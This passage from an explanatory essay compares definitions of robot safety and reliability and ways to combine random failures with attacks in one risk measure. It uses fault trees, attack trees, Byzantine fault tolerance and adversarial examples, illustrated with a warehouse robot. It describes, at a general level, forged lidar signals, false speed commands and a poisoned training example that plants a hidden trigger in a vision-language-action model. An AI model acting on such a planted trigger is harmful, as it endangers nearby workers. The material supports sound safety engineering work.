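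Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting all safety constraints, as shown by a safety case. A safety constraint is a limit on risk or on other aspects of the system, set by stakeholders' requirements. Low total risk would normally be one of several constraints. Others could require a robotaxi to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches, or to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck.

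They argue for looking beyond total risk with a hypothetical case in which driverless cars halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. With invented figures, 100 deaths including 20 pedestrians would become 50 deaths including 40 pedestrians. Everyone else would be much safer, at the pedestrians' expense. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, make the related argument that being safer than a human driver is not a sufficient standard, partly because it permits such transfers of risk.

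Their definition also removes the phrase "in a given environment" from the safety case. A human driver is expected to turn back when a storm makes the road too dangerous, but a driverless car must recognise for itself that it has left the conditions it can handle, and then respond acceptably. In the San Francisco power cut, handling the dark traffic lights was part of a car's driving task. In 2024, Koopman and Widen had asked what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic signals. After the power cut, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

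The definition's weakness is that it does not specify which constraints to include or what to do when stakeholders disagree. If the list is long enough, any objection to a robot could count as a safety objection. Koopman and Widen could answer that "unreasonable risk" involves the same disagreements but leaves them unstated, whereas a written list lets people dispute each item. They also reject reading the old definitions more broadly, because companies have an incentive to choose the reading that is cheapest to comply with.

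### Definitions based on attributes

Feng and colleagues begin with three kinds of safety that developed one after another. Functional safety covers faults in hardware and software, and it developed with industrial robots. Physical safety covers contact between robots and the people working beside them, for example through limits on force and pressure. Behavioural safety covers a machine's own decisions in surroundings it only partly observes. In the warehouse, the timing flaw is a functional safety problem, an arm that presses too hard on a worker is a physical one, and a VLA that steers towards her is a behavioural one. A robot needs all three, because even if it decides to stop in time, it can still hit someone if its brakes fail.

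They define safety as the ability to remain controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned despite random faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and misspecified models. Of the definitions, this one most explicitly combines safety and reliability, because it covers all the causes and includes doing what people want. They also suggest a way to measure each attribute.

| Attribute | Meaning | Proposed measure |
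|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The system's actions stay within set bounds | How often it satisfies its control barrier functions, and how fast its hardware safety stops respond |
| Interpretable | People can understand the reasons for its decisions | How well they can trace its actions back to its inputs |
| Recoverable | It can detect, isolate and compensate for faults while running | How often, and how fast, its fallback routines work after fault injection |
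| Aligned | Its behaviour fits human intentions | How often it completes tasks under reward models that include human-centred limits |

A control barrier function is a formula that stays at or above zero while the system is in a safe state. For the warehouse robot, it could be the distance to the nearest person minus the stopping distance. With a worker 1.2 metres away and a stopping distance of 0.9 metres, the value is 0.3. Fault injection means deliberately putting faults into a system to see how it responds.

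The measures are a useful start, but a test team would have to apply them carefully. If dirt hides the worker from the lidar, the robot calculates its barrier function as if the aisle were empty and gets a value that indicates safety just before it hits her. The team would need to measure her position independently of the robot's sensors. Feng and colleagues also set no minimum for any attribute and give no rule for judging a robot that does well on three and badly on the fourth.

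*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* defines trustworthiness as "sustained safe success", meaning that a robot reliably completes its tasks while risks stay within acceptable limits. A robot fails this definition if it refuses every task or if it completes a task dangerously, which the paper calls "unsafe success". The paper treats capability and safety as the two main requirements and reliability as a supporting property.

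Its levels run from T0, where nobody has substantiated a claim of trustworthiness, to T5, where a controlled process keeps the claim valid as the system and its surroundings change. At T1, the robot performs narrow, largely predefined actions under constant supervision. T2 covers selected skills with a person ready to take over. T3 covers a complete task under tested conditions, and the paper's example is a warehouse robot that picks and places known types of object. A T4 robot can handle foreseeable failures without immediate human help.

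The level applies to a particular robot doing a specific job in a specific place, so the same machine could be at T3 in one warehouse and T0 in another. It depends on capability, safety, system design, evidence and management during use, and a robot cannot rank higher than its weakest safety-critical dimension allows. The paper leaves the numerical limits to standards for each field. Until those exist, two assessors could give the same robot different levels.

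### Reliability that includes safety

Other researchers treat safety as one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied software agents, which are programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks. They divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measured these with 12 metrics. They found that across 15 models and two sets of tasks, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

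Their measure of consistent outcomes for a single task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure reliability separately from ability, but their use of the word differs from the engineering definition, in which a machine that never works has no reliability at all.

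They measure safety as

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

and give the most severe violations a weight of 1 and the mildest a weight of 0.25. An agent that commits one severe violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits four mild ones. A warehouse manager would not consider a crushed worker equivalent to four minor breaches. Partly to avoid hiding such rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration as a separate warning. They also exclude attacks, so their definition cannot serve as a joint one for the warehouse robot without further work.

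### Three test cases

Three invented cases show the differences. In the first, the warehouse robot stops in an empty aisle because of a strip of plastic film and waits for staff. In the second, a worker tells it to stack boxes in front of a fire exit, and it does so perfectly. In the third, a robot has worked for ten years without hurting anyone, but nobody can explain its decisions.

| Definition | Needless stop | Boxes at the fire exit | Harmless but unexplained |
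|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262: no unreasonable risk | Safe if it endangers nobody | Outside its scope, as nothing malfunctioned | Safe if the risk is low |
| UL 4600: acceptable risk, shown by a safety case | Depends on the losses in the safety case | Unsafe if the safety case covers it | Safe only with a convincing argument |
| Koopman and Widen: all constraints met | Unsafe if it breaks a constraint | Unsafe if a constraint keeps exits clear | Acceptable if the safety case holds |
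| Feng and colleagues: four attributes | Less safe, because less aligned | Depends on whose intention counts | Not safe |
| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*: sustained safe success | Not a success | Unsafe success | Level depends on the evidence |
| Rabanser and colleagues: four dimensions of reliability | Consistent if it always happens | Reliable, but less safe if the rules cover exits | Can be reliable |

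Under ISO 26262, the needless stop counts as a lost delivery, which is sensible in an empty aisle. The same reasoning misses the danger when a robotaxi stops in front of an ambulance, because the car followed its design and hit nobody. Defenders of the existing standards could cite ISO 21448 and call the behaviour a gap in the specification, as NHTSA's letter in effect does. That works only if the engineers count a delayed ambulance as a source of harm, but both standards focus on the vehicle's own behaviour.

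Feng and colleagues' definition has the opposite problem. A stop that only delays a box lowers task completion, which lowers alignment and therefore "safety". Delay can be harmful, as when a hospital robot is carrying urgent medicine, but if every late box counts as a safety problem, staff will find it harder to notice the serious problems. Koopman and Widen's constraints handle this better, because the warehouse can forbid stops in front of a fire door and tolerate them elsewhere.

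In the fire exit example, nothing malfunctions, but somebody may die months later. ISO 26262 is of little help here, although ISO 21448 does consider some foreseeable misuse. Alignment with "human intent" is ambiguous, because the robot did what the worker wanted but not what the people behind the door would want. Feng and colleagues could answer that their reward models include limits for this reason, but then their definition depends on somebody having thought of fire exits. The same is true of Koopman and Widen's constraints, a UL 4600 safety case and the list of rules that Rabanser and colleagues check. None of these definitions removes the need to look for hazards. The label "unsafe success" is at least helpful, because the robot would get full marks on a test that records only completed tasks.

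The definitions differ most clearly on the unexplained robot. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, it is unsafe because it lacks one of the four attributes, even though it has injured nobody in ten years. Their best answer is that safety is an ability to cope with faults and attacks that may not have happened yet, so a harmless record is not enough to show it. Without an explanation, engineers have less reason to expect the robot to stay harmless after a software update or a move to another warehouse.

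That is a good reason to want explanations, but it supports interpretability as evidence of safety rather than as part of safety itself. A simple mechanical stop might also provide the evidence, if it limits the robot to a speed and force that cannot injure anyone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes a better distinction by treating the ability to evaluate a system as a supporting property. The robot can also count as safe under the risk-based definitions, but UL 4600 and Koopman and Widen require a safety case, and a decade without injuries may be weak evidence if the robot was rarely near people.

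### One definition, several measures

A joint definition does not have to produce a single number. Shaoshan Liu's *Establishing Standards for Embodied AI*, in Communications of the ACM, defines safety and reliability separately but proposes combining them with performance and usability in one "system score", so that buyers can compare robots easily. However, a more dangerous robot can get a higher score than a safer one.

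Suppose a robot makes 10,000 trips and meets a person in its path on 100 of them. With a sensitive detector, it misses one person and stops needlessly 300 times. With a less sensitive detector, it misses five people and stops needlessly 50 times. If every missed person and every needless stop counts as one failure, the robot achieves safe success on 96.99% of trips with the sensitive detector and 99.45% with the less sensitive one. The less sensitive detector scores higher even though the robot fails to stop for five times as many people.

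*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* avoids this problem by maintaining that capability cannot compensate for uncontrolled physical risk, and Rabanser and colleagues avoid it by keeping safety out of the average. The warehouse can avoid it by setting separate limits on how often the detector misses a person and how often the robot stops needlessly. If no detector setting meets both limits, the manager needs a better detector or a slower robot.

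## Whether one measure of risk can cover random failures and attacks

A limit on how often the warehouse robot misses a person makes sense as long as the robot encounters situations by chance, but an attacker chooses the situation. Anyone who wants a single figure for the robot's risk has to explain how it can cover both random failures and attacks.

### The same failures, weighted differently

Let F be the set of situations in which the robot fails to stop for a person. A situation includes the light, the dust, where everybody is standing and how busy the processor is. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) similarly describes a fault as a subset of all the inputs a system might encounter.

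Reliability engineers weight these situations by the operational profile, P, which is the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in use. The chance that the robot fails in one encounter with a person is then

P(F) = the sum of P(x) over every situation x in F

An attacker can bring about a certain set of situations, A, and needs only one that is also in F, the set of situations in which the system fails. It doesn't matter how rarely that situation would occur by chance.

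Machines can rank in opposite orders under these two views of F. Suppose one robot fails in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, always because of a type of dust cloud that nobody can produce at will. Another fails in only 1 of every 10 million, but the cause is a floor marking that anybody could print. The second robot is a thousand times better when measured by the operational profile, but worse in a warehouse with a malicious visitor.

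It is still possible to write down a combined figure. If a share q of all encounters are attacks, then

risk per encounter = (1 − q) × P(F) + q × P(an attack succeeds)

This formula is valid, and insurers price burglary in much the same way. But they have records of many burglaries in similar buildings, whereas a new kind of robot has no such history. Also, q depends on who has a grudge against the warehouse and what they could gain, so it is not a property of the robot. It can also rise because word gets around that the robot is easy to fool. An engineer who improves the sensors may therefore change q as well as P(F), without being able to measure the change in q.

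### Software flaws lie in between

The timing flaw is always present in the warehouse robot, so chance decides only when the robot meets its trigger. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put this strongly: taken by itself, a program is either correct or incorrect, so its "reliability" means nothing. It acquires a failure rate because its surroundings feed it a random sequence of inputs. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

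1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or approximately 1 − e^(−Kpt)

Suppose the safety controller receives 10 scans a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one scan in a billion is both out of date and dangerous. Over a working year of 4,000 hours, the probability of a failure is about 13%. Now suppose the processor is normally busy for one scan in 10,000, and an attacker keeps it busy all the time. If people step into the robot's path as often as before, the probability that a scan is both out of date and dangerous, p, rises 10,000-fold, and the robot fails about once every three hours. The code is the same in both cases, and only the way the robot meets the failure's trigger has changed.

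How rarely a fault causes errors in normal use is a poor guide to its security risk. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A reliability engineer can reasonably leave such a fault alone, particularly since the repair might introduce a worse one, but someone who knows the trigger could cause the error deliberately.

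Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it no longer does its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The maintainers know the combination, but a customer who buys the software may not. The operating records will usually contain no example of the combination, so they look excellent. If it happens to occur now and then in the customer's plant, the software will fail occasionally, but a malicious insider who knows it could keep the software out of action almost continuously.

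### What failure-free hours can prove

Engineers can put an upper limit on a failure rate even if they have never seen a failure. If the true rate is r per hour and failures arrive at random, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−rt). This falls to 5% when

t = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

If a system runs for 3/r hours without a failure, a team can claim with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below r per hour. A system with a higher rate would pass the same test less than one time in twenty.

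Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails no more than once in a million hours takes about three million hours of testing without a failure. A single robot running day and night would need 342 years, while 300 robots would need a little under 14 months. For 99% confidence, Ladkin gives 4.6 million hours. If one failure occurs during the test, 95% confidence takes about 4.7 million hours.

Aircraft computers need far lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average, testers would have to run one copy for over a million years to see it fail once, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years.

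Repairing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because testers find the most frequent faults first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can be confident that it hasn't only after running the software for a long time. This is a serious problem for a VLA, because the hours it ran before retraining are weak evidence about the new version.

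The calculation also requires, according to Ladkin, that observers notice every failure, that the chance of failure stays constant, and that future inputs follow the same distribution as those in the records. He doubts that anyone could show the last condition holds for an operating system, because the exact sequence of inputs between switching on and switching off will hardly ever occur twice. That seems too strict. A pollster can predict an election from a fair sample of voters. Similarly, the warehouse operator needs to know that next year's aisles, clothing and lighting will resemble this year's, but does not need to have seen every possible camera image.

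An attack deliberately breaks that condition. If nobody forged lidar signals during the three million hours, the robots were never tested against forged signals, and another three million hours of the same use would not change that. The result limits P(F), the probability of the failure set F under ordinary use, but it does not show that F is empty, and an attacker can put all the probability on a single member of F.

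Ladkin describes a moderately critical program that its developer had deliberately designed not to depend on satellite navigation signals. The developer assured the assessors that it didn't, but when they switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. The dependence could have gone unnoticed however long the software ran without jamming.

A system's track record can provide some evidence of how well it resists attacks if attacks are part of its ordinary use. For example, a website that blocks thousands of break-in attempts a day has a meaningful record against the people who make them. But that record is little evidence of how the site would hold up against a more skilled attacker who has not tried yet.

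### Redundancy and shared causes

Because testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates directly, engineers often calculate them from the rates of the parts. Suppose the warehouse robot has three distance sensors and follows the majority. Each is blind with a probability of p = 0.0001 when a person is in the path. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two are blind together is

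3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.00000003

If their failures were independent, three sensors would be over 3,000 times better than one. But dust from one burst sack can cover all three windows, which is a common-cause failure. If each sensor fails with probability 0.0001, and 5% of its failures come from causes that blind all three at once, those shared causes contribute 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005. Independent failures add almost nothing, so three sensors are only about 20 times better than one. Better sensors of the same type would help little if they all collect the same dust.

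An attack that reaches all three sensors removes the benefit of voting. If equipment that can spoof one lidar also spoofs its two identical neighbours at the same moment, all three give the same wrong reading and the vote accepts it. The figure of 0.00000003 came from multiplying independent probabilities, which doesn't apply here because the three failures are a single event.

The usual remedy is to use different designs. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams fail together less often than identical copies would, but much more often than they would if their failures were independent. This is partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Suppose two person detectors from different companies never miss anybody in clear air, but each misses one person in ten in fog. If there is fog 1% of the time, each detector misses 1 person in 1,000 overall. If their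 misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million encounters. In fact, they do so once in 10,000, because all the misses occur in fog. If someone fills the aisle with artificial fog, the rate rises to once in 100.

It is also hard to test whether two versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot confirm independence at the very low failure rates where engineers most want to rely on it, because confirming it would take as much testing as the redundancy was supposed to save.

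### Fault trees and attack trees

A fault tree links an unwanted event, such as "the robot does not stop", to its causes through a series of gates. An AND gate requires all the events below it to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one. Attack trees have the same structure, with an attacker's goal at the top and the possible steps toward it at the bottom. According to *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021), engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in 1961 to study missiles, and a forerunner of attack trees followed thirty years later.

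In their basic form, fault trees and attack trees are mathematically the same. Both reduce to a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event. This list does not depend on probabilities, so it can include both faults and attacks.

The difference appears when analysts add numbers. Suppose an OR gate has two routes below it, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. In a fault tree, these might be a dirty window and a loose connector. Either can happen, whether or not the other does, so the result is

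0.1 + 0.2 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.28

In an attack tree, the routes might be false light and altered software. Budde and colleagues explain that analysts usually take the larger probability, 0.2, because they assume an attacker will try only the most promising route. That is reasonable for an attacker who gets one attempt. An attacker who loses nothing by failing could try both routes, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 0.28.

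Time also adds up differently in attacks than in random failures. Two parts can wear out at the same time, but a lone attacker may have to carry out two steps one after the other, in which case their times are added. Attack trees also often include measures that don't apply to random causes of failure such as dust. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) lists the minimum time, cost and skill needed for a successful attack among the typical measures. To find the minimum cost, an analyst takes the cheapest branch at an OR gate and adds up the branches at an AND gate.

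Suppose the same OR gate combines a dirty window, which has a probability of 0.1, with an attack that has a 0.2 chance of success if attempted. If q is the probability that someone attempts the attack, and the attempt is independent of the dirt, the probability of the gate's output is 0.1 + 0.18q. This ranges from 0.1 to 0.28 depending on q, which the tree does not provide. Budde and colleagues note that the probabilities of basic attack steps are very hard to know, which is one reason to prefer the maximum.

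### Trees that combine faults and attacks

Several methods put random failures and attacks in one diagram. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) introduced attack-fault trees, which combine accidental failures and attack steps under the same gates, and proposed using them to calculate the likelihood, cost and impact of a disruption. A simpler method replaces one event in a fault tree with an attack tree. In *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024), Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues do this for a water distribution network, replacing an event that an older fault tree had labelled only "threat" with a contamination attack that has several steps. Their query language lets an analyst check, for instance, whether an attacker who can spend at most 30 units could raise the probability of a water quality failure to 0.12 or more. They had not yet built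 software to run such combined queries.

Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 models that cover safety and security together, seven of which combine fault trees with attack trees. Only five of the 14 can express all four ways in which safety and security requirements interact, and two of those five cannot produce numbers. None of the 14 introduced a new construct or measure for these interactions. Analysts had tried the models mostly on small examples, although large case studies exist for safety and for security separately. Kolb and colleagues conclude that the interactions are "still ill-understood". Their search ended in 2020, so this conclusion does not cover later models.

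Some models make no distinction between an attack and a failure. All existing fault tree software still works with these models, and the cause of a disruption may not matter. But an analyst can't use them to study how a measure against attacks affects failures, or vice versa.

The developers of one such model suggest that an attack is very unlikely to matter if it can succeed only alongside several improbable failures. This argument is especially doubtful. Kolb and colleagues reply that the same is true of any event, and a stronger objection is that an attacker can wait for those failures to occur.

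*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) shows how much an attacker gains by waiting. It gives failures a probability and attacks a cost, without converting one into the other. In its example, losing either of a system's two components shuts the system down. A component is lost only if it fails, which has a probability of 0.5, and the attacker also spends 10 units attacking it. The attacker's best choices depend on what he can see.

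| What the attacker does | Most he can spend | Chance of shutting the system down |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks one component without knowing about failures | 10 | 0.5 |
| Attacks both components without knowing about failures | 20 | 0.75 |
| Looks first, then attacks a component that has failed | 10 | 0.75 |

An attacker who checks for failures first gets a better result for half the money. He spends 7.5 units on average, because a quarter of the time he finds no failure and spends nothing. The analysis produces a Pareto front, the list of choices where the attacker cannot improve his chances without spending more. Earlier analyses of attack-fault trees had not calculated the whole front. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg applied the method to an oil pipeline. The method assumes that failures are independent, so it also has difficulty with shared causes.

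Combined trees can also be useful without numbers. Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, examined a cloud service from the Argentine company Ascentio Technologies that lets satellite operators send commands and receive data. Their tree contains faults, attacks and defences, and they list 22 minimal cut sets with any defences that work against each. Dividing the network into segments deals with ten of the cut sets, while six have no defence. Another defence removes the danger from a software bug and, combined with a second defence, stops a particular attack. Separate safety and security teams might each have judged that shared defence too expensive, because each would have seen only part of its benefit.

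One of the 22 sets listed as minimal includes an event that is also listed as a cut set by itself, so either the larger set is not minimal or two different events share a label. This does not affect the main finding, but it shows that such tables need checking even when they contain no probabilities.

### Measuring an attacker's effort

Littlewood and colleagues proposed effort as an alternative to time for measuring security against attacks. A system can run for ever without a security breach if nobody attacks it, so hours of operation are a poor measure of the strain on its defences. Effort would include the attacker's money, time, skill and experience. Engineers could then state the average effort needed for a breach, or the probability that the system withstands a given effort, much as they now state the average time to failure.

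The scale also works for cases that can't sensibly be measured in time. Whether a bribe succeeds depends on its size and hardly at all on how long it takes. If somebody plants a hidden function during development, nearly all the effort comes before the system exists, and triggering the function later is trivial.

A warehouse manager would still like to know the probability that an attack will succeed this year. Calculating it requires estimates of how much effort a breach takes and how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Suppose that deceiving the robot takes 200 hours of work on average, and that breaches follow the same exponential pattern as random failures, with effort in place of time. If attackers put in a total of 20 hours a year, the probability of at least one breach in a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. If the robot becomes a popular target and they put in 400 hours,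 the probability rises to 86%, even though the robot itself has not changed.

For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues preferred to describe how secure a system is against a given amount of effort, without assuming how much effort attackers would make. They concluded that nobody can model accidental and intentional breaches as one process, as a single measure would require, without knowing how attackers' effort is spread over time. Their proposal was tentative, and they listed open questions that only experiments could settle.

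Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had data from such experiments. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes one in which the researchers invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded what the students did.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) suggests, from these and similar data, that attackers go through three phases. They seldom succeed while they are learning. Then they try well-known methods and succeed much more often. Once those run out, they have to invent new methods, and success becomes rare again. During the middle phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which also describes random failures, so ordinary reliability methods might apply to that phase.

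The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a common scale, but it comes from students using known methods on a 1990s computer system. The experiments help least with the invention of new methods, which matters most for the warehouse robot because others can easily copy a method once it exists.

Industry mostly uses ratings instead. ISO/SAE 21434 grades the feasibility of an attack as high, medium, low or very low. Assessors can base the grade on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires. These factors are close to what Littlewood and colleagues meant by effort, but the grades only rank attacks. They can't be added together or compared with a failure rate such as one per million hours.

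Some combined models measure random failures and attacks separately. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg describes one that gives each minimal cut set a probability for its faults and a low, medium or high rating for its attacks. An analyst can still discard any design that is worse than another on both measures.

### Planning for the worst case

Another approach assumes a limit on what can go wrong instead of estimating its probability. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine if the faulty component may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different partners. The term applies whether the cause is an attacker or a damaged chip.

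Three computers are not enough to tolerate one such fault. Suppose A tells B to stop the robot, while C reports that A said to drive on. B cannot tell whether A sent contradictory messages or C passed on a false one. With a fourth computer, D, B has three accounts of A's message and can follow the majority. In general, it takes

3m + 1 parties to tolerate m traitors

so two traitors require seven parties. Signatures that nobody can forge reduce the number, because C could then no longer misquote A.

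The warehouse robot's sensors need fewer copies if one trustworthy controller reads them all. Suppose five sensors measure the distance to the nearest person and two give false readings. The middle value is still correct, or lies between two correct ones. If half or more of the sensors give false readings, no method can guarantee the right answer. With four sensors, two may report a person at 1.2 metres while the other two report an empty aisle. The readings are the same whichever pair the attacker controls.

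The same limit applies when a controller estimates position and speed from a series of measurements. It can recover the true state only if fewer than half the sensors are corrupt, and often it can tolerate fewer than that. To tolerate k corrupt sensors, the controller must be able to work out the state from the sensors left after removing any 2k. Otherwise, two different states could each match the readings from all but k sensors. A wheel sensor that measures speed but not position cannot replace a lidar, so the number of sensors alone can overstate how many corrupt ones the controller can tolerate.

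These guarantees hold no matter how well the attacker times the attack, which no failure rate can ensure. Their weakness is that they depend on the assumed number, m or k. If an engineer assumes that at most one of three lidars is false, the guarantee does not cover equipment that deceives all three. Every robot fails against an attacker with no limits, who can replace the controller's program or cut the brake cables. A worst-case analysis is therefore useful only after someone has specified what the attacker can do.

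### A joint statement for the warehouse robot

Avižienis and colleagues already expect a specification to state how frequent and severe failures may be, for named classes of fault and a given environment. For the warehouse robot, a statement that covers chance and attacks could have two parts:

- In these aisles, with the usual dust, traffic and speed, the robot fails to stop for a person in its path less than once in a million hours, at 95% confidence.
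- Somebody who can send false signals to one distance sensor, but cannot touch the robot or log in to it, cannot prevent it from stopping in time, even if another sensor is already blind.

The rate of random failures can be estimated from records and tests, but the bound on attacks has to come mainly from an analysis of the design, since a better attacker might succeed where a few testers failed. The bound also needs regular review, because more people fit its description of an attacker as equipment gets cheaper.

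The requirement includes the words "even if another sensor is already blind" because an attacker can wait for a sensor to go blind. With three sensors, one dirty window and one forged signal make a false majority. If each sensor is blind for 0.01% of the time and they fail independently, at least one is blind for about 1.2 hours in a working year of 4,000 hours. That adds very little to the failure rate, but it gives an attacker who can see the dirt plenty of time to act. The warehouse could fit five sensors and use the middle reading. It could also have the robot stop whenever it detects a dirty window, but this would mean fewer deliveries and would work only if the robot did detect the dirt.

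A manager with a limited budget still has to choose, and two figures can be enough to make that choice. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Option | Chance failures per million hours | Work needed for the easiest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robot as it is | 8 | 5 days |
| Self-cleaning lidar | 2 | 5 days |
| Second sensor of a different kind | 3 | 40 days |

Both purchases are better than doing nothing, but the self-cleaning lidar protects better against dust and the second sensor protects better against attackers. Suppose the manager believes that nobody would spend 40 days attacking a warehouse robot. The second sensor is then the better choice if attacks on the robot with the self-cleaning lidar would succeed more than once per million hours, which is once a year in a fleet of 250 robots. The manager only needs to judge whether the attack rate is likely to be above or below that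 level.

This comes close to a single measure of risk, and it is a fair answer to people who say that attacks and failures can never share a scale. But it treats every failure to stop as equally bad, and it requires a judgment about attackers that testing the robot cannot provide. If the manager thinks the rate could as easily be zero as ten, adding it to the failures from dust would only hide the disagreement, and it is more useful to keep the two columns separate.

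## Whether attacks and faults have the same effects and can be told apart

A manager who counts random failures and attacks separately has to classify each incident as one or the other. The robot's own data may not be enough to do this, because both can spread through the robot's systems in the same way and cause the same collision.

### Three routes to a wrong movement

Feng and colleagues trace three example attacks from their point of entry to the motors. In the first, forged laser light makes a lidar detect an object that isn't there, and the vehicle brakes hard. In the second, an outside program joins the robot's internal message network, which doesn't check identities, and sends a false speed command that takes the motors beyond their safe limits. In the third, someone adds a harmful example to the training data, and the VLA learns a hidden behaviour that only a particular scene triggers,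 perhaps long after the robot has entered service.

They also name accidental causes that enter at similar points.

| Route | Attack | Accidental counterpart | What follows in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a sensor | Forged lidar signals | Fog, glare, dirt or a sensor out of calibration | The planner treats a false scene as real |
| Through middleware | A false speed command | Lost messages, clock drift or an overloaded processor | The motors act on information that doesn't fit the situation |
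| Through training or updates | A poisoned training example | A corrupted update, incompatible versions or wrong settings | The robot keeps a wrong behaviour until someone corrects it |

Training data that nobody has tampered with can also produce something like a hidden trigger. Suppose none of the recordings of aisles with yellow floor tape happen to include a person. The VLA may learn that yellow tape means a clear aisle and keep driving whenever it sees the tape. Testers have a fair chance of finding this mistake because the warehouse is full of yellow tape, whereas an attacker would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

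The later stages process a false scan or command the same way whatever its origin, so some defences work against both attacks and accidents. Rejecting outdated messages protects a controller from a slow network and from an attacker who resends old messages. A digital signature stops both tampered and corrupted updates, but not a faulty update that the manufacturer signed.

Taking the same route doesn't make an accident as dangerous as an attack, because an attacker can search for a harmful combination.

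### Random noise and chosen errors

Research on image classifiers gives a rough idea of how much difference that search makes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, linked errors under random noise to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them.

Suppose an image consists of n colour values between 0 and 1, and random noise with standard deviation σ changes each one independently along a bell curve. The classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

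d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with noise of 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The noise is much larger, with a typical length of σ × √n. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common input size for VLAs, has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of 0.1 × 388, or about 39. A well-chosen change can therefore cause an error even though it is nearly 170 times smaller than typical noise.

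This is because only one of the 150,528 directions leads straight to the boundary. Random noise typically moves the image by about 0.1 in that direction, however many pixels there are, and the rest of the noise doesn't bring the image closer to the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into that direction.

The same formula shows why a low random error rate is weak evidence of resistance to attack. If engineers cut the error rate under noise by a factor of 10,000, from one in a hundred to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.48, so an attacker needs a change only about twice as large.

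Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images from two standard collections lay close to the predicted relationship. They also cite a theorem showing that, for any shape of boundary and a given error rate under noise, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most the formula's d, so a flat boundary is the best case.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that a well-trained network's ordinary mistakes on an artificial visual task were mostly close calls that people would also find difficult. Adversarial changes, however, could cause obvious mistakes almost anywhere. These errors fell by 90% when the altered images had to be ones the task could naturally produce.

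The link between noise and attacks may apply only partly to robots. The formula describes one answer to one image, while a robot acts on a stream of images. The robot may correct a mistake when it sees the next image, or the mistake may take it into a situation its training didn't cover and lead to more mistakes. Fog and forged lidar signals also change the data in large, structured ways that don't resemble pixel noise. And a VLA outputs movements, where there may be no sharp boundary between right and wrong.

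Over many movements, deliberate errors can add up to much more than random ones. If each of 100 movements is off by 1 centimetre, forwards or backwards at random, most of the errors cancel and the arm typically ends up about 10 centimetres off. If all the errors are in the same direction and nothing corrects them, the arm ends up a metre off. An attacker's printed pattern that stays in view could cause this, but so could a badly calibrated camera.

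### Natural disturbances and camera faults

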